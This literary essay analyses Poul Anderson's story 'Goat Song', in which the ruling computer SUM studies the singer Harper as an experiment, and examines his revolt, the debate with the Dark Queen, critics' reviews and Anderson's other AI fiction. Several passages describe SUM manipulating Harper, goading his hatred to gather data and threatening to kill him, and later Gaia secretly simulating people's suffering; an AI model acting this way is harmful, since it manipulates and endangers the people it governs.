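SUM's manner does little to show whether the Queen is right. It tells Harper it is glad he came, and it chuckles at his threat, but Harper believes it calculates how everything it says will affect him. He insists there is "nullity" beneath its reasoning, yet when SUM hesitates over his case, he imagines a hand passing across a puzzled face. SUM uses Harper's own voice in the interview, which would encourage him to hear a person in it whether or not one was there.

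During the half-year when the Queen is linked to SUM, she is "integral, another component of It". Unless the link shuts down her awareness, SUM then contains at least one conscious mind. Harper draws some hope from this, and she tells him that she does too. But when he stands before her throne, her face does not show whether she can see him. At their next meeting she whispers that she is sorry, so she knows by then what happened in the fortress, but she could have learned it afterwards.

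SUM has no feelings of its own, so it appointed a woman to report on the feelings of its people. She is a poor source of information about them. She is centuries old and believes she is the last chaste woman alive. Petitioners normally queue to speak into a recorder, and a computer analyses what they said. They hide their feelings from her behind a brief, solemn ceremony. When Harper sings to her about his grief, she is astonished and says she did not know such strong feelings still existed. The upbringing SUM gave its people left them few strong feelings for her to report.

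### The enemy as an experiment

This makes Harper unusually valuable. After studying him while he slept, SUM tells him that he has given it new insights into human psychology. It considers him superstitious and diagnoses his love for one woman as "sexual monomania". But unlike most misfits, who cannot manage their lives, Harper is "strong and realistic enough to cope with the world".

When Harper fails the look-back test, SUM loses him as a prophet and decides to study him as an enemy. Shut out of the fortress, he charges the wall headfirst, hoping to smash his skull. A winged machine catches him and tells him, again in his own voice, that he is free to go. It says that he is obviously going to oppose SUM forever and that this is "a valuable chance to collect data".

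SUM warns Harper because it wants his hatred at full strength. A half-hearted rebel would teach it little about what a determined one could do. The warning also gives Harper, who was trying to kill himself a minute earlier, a reason to live.

SUM promises that nobody will restrain the harper "on any orders of Mine", but the promise doesn't cover people who act without orders. During his winter as a beggar, he sometimes has to run from people who want to arrest him and have his brain scrubbed. SUM can safely make the promise because its citizens have learned to restrain people like him without being told to.

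Letting him go is still a gamble. It makes sense only if the data are worth more than the expected damage:

V > p × L

Here V is the value of the data, L is the loss if Harper brings SUM down, and p is the probability that he will. If L is a million times V, p has to be below one in a million for the risk to be worth taking. But SUM has just called the situation "unprecedented", so it has no earlier cases from which to estimate such a small probability. It might answer that somebody like Harper was bound to turn up eventually, and that studying the first one would prepare it for the next. That would be a reason to watch him closely, but hardly a reason to goad him.

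### What SUM failed to foresee

SUM discovers a gap in its knowledge when Harper's library search turns up the myth of Orpheus, which SUM had never connected with him. SUM says the match brings "a new and indeterminate quantity" into its calculations. Harper wrote the search program himself, using skills he had learned through an education that SUM designed.

This oversight is remarkable because the myth was in SUM's own files and SUM had spent weeks examining Harper's mind. It had even set him the same condition that the rulers of the underworld set Orpheus, without noticing that it was acting out the story. SUM most likely missed this because it held the old records in contempt. It had classed them as misleading because they contained no measurements, so it had no reason to look in them for a forecast.

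SUM's predictions about Harper are otherwise quite good:

| What SUM expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Harper would behave in the interview much as he did, so it re-created the woman beforehand | Correct |
| He would probably keep his promises as a prophet | Never tested, because he looked back |
| The walk would be harder than he thought | Correct |
| The warning would provoke his utmost effort | Correct in the end, after a winter of madness |

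SUM does best inside the fortress, where it controls what Harper sees and hears and can calm his emotions before they talk. In the library he has access to ideas that SUM did not choose for him. SUM admitted to him earlier that parts of the human mind "won't yield to computation", but went ahead with the experiment.

SUM has no way of knowing whether Harper will go along with the myth or refuse, now that he has read it too. The myth describes how the singer dies, so it should otherwise help SUM.

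SUM tells Harper on the screen that he is an experiment, and that it will have him killed if it computes "a significant probability" of serious disturbance. This rule protects SUM only against dangers it can calculate, and it has just said that one of the quantities is indeterminate. Harper replies that he is going to terminate SUM, switches off the screen and goes out to preach to the people waiting in the street. Hundreds gather to listen, and SUM does not stop him. A voice orders his arrest only after he has cut off his bracelet in front of the whole planet, and the order is for "correction" rather than death.

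## Harper's revolt and what it costs

Harper vows to destroy SUM within minutes of losing the dead woman a second time, but he spends months looking for a reason he can give other people. He goes off alone into canyons and mountains to ask what man is and why, questions his contemporaries dismiss as empirically meaningless. "No revelation is given me," he admits. He comes down convinced that SUM must go because "the human spirit cannot exist in the same reality as It", but he still cannot say what reality would be right for human beings or how they could reach it.

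Harper has already tried his best argument on the young people who follow him. He tells them that even if they were right to expect eternal life in SUM, "it would not be right that you should be right". He says a thing should not be "the lord of man", and people should not spend their lives in fear of losing them.

This argument would hold even if SUM were honest and governed well. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master can stop being kind at any time. Harper is also shrewd about fear. The promise of resurrection was supposed to make people less afraid of death, but someone who expects to live for thousands of years has far more to lose if the system fails. Thrakia's panic when Harper merely mentions an asteroid suggests he is right.

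### The debate on the library steps

Harper's listeners want the Dark Queen to answer the questions that have been keeping them awake. She arrives at dusk in an unlit city, and small flying robots televise the meeting to the whole planet. Before it begins, Harper quietly asks her to join him and help free the world. She refuses without telling him he is mistaken, saying, "I have been too long with It."

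In public she asks what he means by freedom, and he says it is to feel, to venture and to wonder, "to become men again". She replies that he means to become beasts, and asks whether he would demolish the machines that keep people alive. He says yes. When she asks whether he has considered the chaos, he says that is necessary too.

Her objection is stronger than she makes it sound. If SUM stopped running the cities, many people would die within weeks, including children and people who had never heard of Harper. Most of the crowd has just shouted him down, so he can hardly claim they have agreed to the risk.

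Harper doesn't dispute any of this. He says that the machines were once good and useful, but that people let them grow "like a cancer", so only destruction and a new beginning will help. He never explains why people couldn't cut the machines back to a useful size. He could reasonably have argued that any part of SUM left running might grow back, because its programme makes it expand and people were glad to hand over their decisions the first time. The Queen doesn't offer a compromise either, and nobody in the story suggests keeping the power stations and taking back the decisions.

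Harper next defends the freedom to suffer. "We will not be men without the freedom to know suffering," he says, and he believes that suffering leads to enlightenment. His argument draws on his own grief. Grief comes with loving someone, and a society that treats it with drugs and brain surgery may end up with people who love nobody enough to grieve, which is what Harper thinks he sees around him.

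That is a good reason to refuse the pills from the medicine cabinet, but a poor one for causing a famine. Each person could claim the freedom to suffer by declining treatment, whereas Harper's plan would force suffering on everyone. The Queen misses this distinction. She could also have pointed to Harper himself, since the woman's death made him see more clearly but also drove him mad for a winter.

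Instead she ridicules him. She asks whether he believes in some "undefined ultimate vagueness" behind the measurable universe, and invites him to offer a little proof. Harper refuses and tells her to prove that nothing exists beyond words and equations, and that he has no right to look for it. Nobody could prove the first. The second demand is fair, because SUM plans to destroy the old books, and anyone who wants to shut down an inquiry should say why. She has no answer to it. But Harper is asking people to give up their food and power partly for the sake of this mystery, and he needs a better reason than her failure to disprove it.

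Her last spoken argument is that Harper calls SUM cruel only because it refused him a favour. A bad motive does not make a claim false, and people often notice an injustice only once it affects them. She could have done much more damage by telling the crowd about the bargain he offered on the ride to the fortress, when he was willing to trade away the freedom he now asks them to die for. Harper claims elsewhere that he wants SUM destroyed "not in revenge, not in hate, not in fear", but near the end he is still telling the dead woman that SUM's fall will release her.

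Harper does not answer the charge. He tells the crowd that SUM cannot raise the dead, but he never repeats the argument he gave the young people, that SUM's rule would be wrong even if it could raise them. That argument is harder to refute, but it might not have moved a crowd that expected to live forever.

### The bracelet

The Queen laughs in reply and points at Harper's soul bracelet. He is telling everyone else to give up on resurrection while he keeps his own record safe.

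This is the only objection Harper answers completely. He asks for a knife and an ax and waits with folded arms while the crowd passes them from hand to hand. The man who brings them up the steps kneels to him. Harper slashes beneath the bracelet on his left wrist, cutting its connections to his body, then pulls his hand free and throws the bracelet down. "You meant it!" shrieks the Queen, who had evidently thought he was bluffing. He smashes the bracelet with the ax, and the living material inside withers in the night air.

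How much Harper gives up by destroying his record depends on whether SUM will keep its promise of resurrection. He has just said that SUM will never raise anyone, and if he believes that, he thinks the record is worthless and he is losing nothing. The crowd believes the promise, so they think he is giving up thousands of years of life. This convinces them that he is sincere, but it is not evidence that he is right about SUM.

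Harper's death may not be final. SUM analysed his mind while he slept in the fortress, and Anderson does not say whether it kept the results. If it did, it could perhaps grow another Harper, who would remember singing to the Queen on the road but not walking through the tunnels.

The response to Harper's speech helps his case more than the speech did. A voice orders his arrest "for correction." He has damaged only his own wrist and bracelet, although he has also been calling for the destruction of the machines. The crowd fights the monitors, and people die in the riot. Twenty or more of them break away and surround him. He last sees the Queen with a military robot standing guard over her.

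His new followers lose their bracelets in the same way. Some then become outlaw missionaries, but most put on imitation bracelets and go home to spread his message in secret. Harper notes that the first group does not reproach him for "having cost them all they were". He may mean only their homes and their places in society. If he means their records, the remark is odd, because he has just announced that there is no life in SUM.

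### Harper becomes a god

"In me is the godhead which can do no wrong," Harper says, immediately after describing the riot. His movement comes to resemble the system it is fighting:

| | SUM | Harper |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Harper's walk declares it "all-powerful, all-wise, all-good" | He claims a godhead that "can do no wrong" |
| Souls | Machines collect the bracelets of the dead | He takes them from the living "with the Knife and the Ax" |
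| Rebirth | It grows a new body from the record | He holds a ritual after the bracelet comes off |
| What believers expect | That they will return from the dead | That he has returned from the dead |
| An enemy's hatred | It provokes Harper's, to collect data | He counts on the women's, to get himself killed |

The knife and the ax were ordinary tools when the man carried them up the steps. By the time of the war their names are capitalized, like the Winged Heels. Harper had told the crowd that if they lived bravely and died they might be God, but he soon reserves that status for himself. He had also assured the young people that they were not parts in a machine. Yet when he preaches outside the library, he is pleased that "my music is being played on their nervestrings", and he calls this his entire purpose.

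Harper cannot control what he has started. A group of women who have also torn off their bracelets ambush monitors in the wildcountry and practise cruel rites. They believe that the final reality is female. Harper refuses their offer of a "mystic marriage" because he considers himself married to the dead woman, and they hate him for refusing.

He goes to meet them anyway, and tells the few followers with him to wait for his return. He reveals the real plan only in the thoughts he addresses to the dead woman. "The god must die," he tells her, so that his followers will believe he has risen and lives forever, and will then "conquer the world".

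Harper is now lying to people and reviving myth to control them, as he accused SUM and the Queen of doing on the library steps. In his defence, he thinks his life is repeating an old story, and he expects his wedding to happen again when "this cycle of the world has closed", so he may believe he will come back in some sense. But he describes the plan in terms of what his followers will believe, and he hides it from them.

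Harper does differ from SUM. His followers choose to join him, and the blood makes the immediate harm obvious. He takes no comfort or wealth from the movement, and he intends to die before it wins. His death would remove one danger but create another, because nobody could ask him what he had meant. The women's sect has already taken his message in a direction he dislikes, while he is still alive to object.

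### The winter of barbarism

Harper's enemies say that he would destroy civilisation and doesn't care whether war, famine and pestilence return. He does not deny it. He says the accusations satisfy him because they show that he has made people angry, and anger is as human as any other emotion.

Harper thinks of history as a year. He sees his own time as the autumn of mankind, which needs a gale to bring SUM down. After that he expects "the winter of barbarism", and then the spring of a new and "(perhaps) more human civilization". His friends are risking their lives in the revolt, and they seem to expect peace and brotherhood within their lifetimes. "I know otherwise," he says, but there is no sign that he tells them.

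Anderson gives no figures for the coming winter. In 1800, before machines did much of the farming, about one billion people lived on Earth, and most worked on the land. SUM's citizens have automated factories and visit the woods for a few weeks a year. Even if there were only a billion of them, they would need years to learn to feed themselves by the methods of 1800, and famine would come before they had learned.

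A defender of Harper could reply that SUM might otherwise rule for thousands of years. If life under SUM is as deprived as he says, the people who would gain from its fall could eventually far outnumber those who died in the winter. Waiting would also make a revolt harder, because SUM may have destroyed the old books by then.

But the winter is the only part of the forecast Harper is sure of. The people who would starve are alive now and mostly oppose him, while the "perhaps" applies to a civilisation none of them would see. He also preaches that SUM is doomed, just as his listeners are. If SUM will fall anyway, people would do better to learn to live without it first, but he makes no plans to teach them.

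### Does the story endorse him?

Harper narrates the whole story, which encourages readers to take his side. They share his grief, hear his songs and see SUM treat him as an experiment. Even SUM's representative has tears in her eyes when she meets him. Nearly every page makes it harder for readers to want SUM to survive.

Most of the evidence against Harper comes from his own narration. He says that he went insane, and he is the only witness to his recovery. He narrates in the present tense, so he cannot correct himself in hindsight. He also reports things that a propagandist would leave out, such as the deaths in the riot and his enemies' remark about "a madman's giggle". "The wholeness of mankind, which I am bringing back, has its horrors," he says. Anderson probably did not mean readers to accept the claim that he can do no wrong, since it comes so soon after the killing.

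The title literally translates the Greek word for tragedy, but that leaves open whether Harper is right to revolt. Tragic heroes usually help bring about their own ruin, yet some of them are in the right. Audiences generally side with Antigone, for example, who dies for burying her brother. One traditional explanation of the Greek word is that the singers performed at the sacrifice of a goat, and on that reading Harper is both the singer and the goat.

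The final scene has a hopeful setting. The story opens in autumn, which Harper calls "the funeral pyre of the year", and ends just before spring. The equinox is three days away, the traditional interval between Jesus's death and resurrection, and Easter falls soon after it. But Anderson ends the story before Harper dies. The last thing Harper sees is a group of people he has helped to free, waiting to kill him. Anderson shows no resurrection, real or faked, and no better civilisation.

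Anderson seems to agree with Harper about SUM but to distrust what Harper has become. That would explain why he gave the Queen objections Harper cannot answer and made the rebels so frightening.

### What critics made of it

Most reviewers are more interested in the myth and the prose than in the ethics of the revolt. Nicholas Whyte, in From the Heart of Europe, discusses the politics most, calling the story a libertarian parable with Christian echoes. He compares it with Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars*, in which a young man also leaves an unchanging, mechanised city and finds a new purpose in the country. Clarke's hero goes off in a spaceship and leaves the city to adjust to what he has discovered, while Harper comes back in a rage to smash the system. Anderson's countryside is also lawless, unlike the civilised one in Clarke's novel.

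The word "libertarian" fits Harper's complaint better than his remedy. He objects to a ruler that makes everyone's decisions, but he wants his followers to conquer the world and never mentions rights or limits on power. Anderson neither shows the narrator's killing nor names Thrakia in the scene, so Whyte's further claim that she eventually kills him is a guess, though a natural one.

Rich Horton, in Black Gate, was "tremendously impressed" when he first read the story as a boy, but it affected him less more than four decades later. He had come to notice Anderson's stylistic habits and found them tiresome, though he still liked the many names for the dead woman. Retelling a Greek myth as science fiction now seemed stale to him, which he allowed might not be Anderson's fault. The computer that controls a whole civilisation, a common device at the time, no longer had the same effect. None of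 these complaints applies to the argument between Harper and the Queen, which does not depend on the computer being a new idea.

The reviewer at SF Magazines was warmer, calling it a "lyrically written tragedy" and "very good, near excellent". He singled out the walk from the fortress for its suspense and gave the revolt a single sentence. Faith L. Justice, reviewing Anderson's last collection for Strange Horizons, found the language "lush and lyrical" and described the story as "one man's fight against a sterile computer-controlled society", which is how Harper himself would describe it. None of the four discusses Harper's claim to be a god or the famine he is prepared to accept.

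### Anderson's politics and his other machines

Anderson's sympathies were with the individual against the state. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes his outlook as a "romantic Libertarian individualism", most at home far from large cities. In Lan's Lantern (1998), a fan magazine's special issue on him, the novelist Harry Turtledove called him a "conspicuous lover of freedom for all mankind". Anderson's novel *The High Crusade* (1960), in which medieval English knights capture an alien spaceship, even explores a case for feudalism. Black Gate's *From Woking to Ansby* reads it as contrasting a society of local loyalties with a unitary state that tolerates no smaller loyalty, but notes that it keeps the ferocity of the Middle Ages mostly offstage. "Goat Song" shows more openly what might replace the state.

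Harper's preference for a short, brave life over an endless, managed one also appears early in Anderson's work. In a 1973 essay reprinted in Lan's Lantern, the critic Sandra Miesel discusses Anderson's fantasy novel *The Broken Sword* (1954), in which an immortal elf envies human beings. The elf thinks "a life like a falling star, bright across the dark" is better than an immortality that can see nothing beyond itself. SUM's citizens, though mortal, have been trying to live like these elves. Miesel compares the elves to a courtly society so static that it petrifies, and says Anderson always maintained that mortals were superior.

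Anderson did not romanticise collapse, however. His first novel, *Vault of the Ages* (1952), takes place on a ruined Earth, in something like the winter Harper predicts. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes its young hero as defying his people's superstitious taboos against science and using knowledge from before the fall to save them from worse barbarians, so he would have had little sympathy for Harper's revolt.

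Two other works show how Anderson's treatment of computers and power changed. In "Sam Hall" (1953), written during the McCarthy era, an insider sparks a revolution against an oppressive system, according to Strange Horizons. He plants an imaginary rebel in the government's computer records, so the computer is a tool that either side can use. In "Goat Song" the computer is the government. In *Genesis* (2000) an artificial intelligence called Gaia rules Earth, and people discover that they could not make war even if they wanted to, according to Kirkus Reviews. Gaia secretly runs simulations of alternative histories in which untold numbers of people suffer, and Kirkus also reports that it has re-created real human beings and set them loose on Earth. It therefore does on a vast scale what SUM does with Harper and the dead woman. *Genesis* also has a counterpart to the Dark Queen. Publishers Weekly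 describes this character, Laurinda Ashcroft, as a human interface to a supercomputer that later becomes part of Gaia. Unlike the Queen, whom SUM chose, Ashcroft chooses to merge with her machine. SUM's curiosity also reappears, at least among Gaia's fellow intelligences elsewhere in the galaxy, which create life to watch it develop. Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Poul Anderson's Two AI Future Histories* (2017) contrasts them with the machines in his *Harvest of Stars* novels of the 1990s, which lose interest in the outside universe once everything in it fits their theory.
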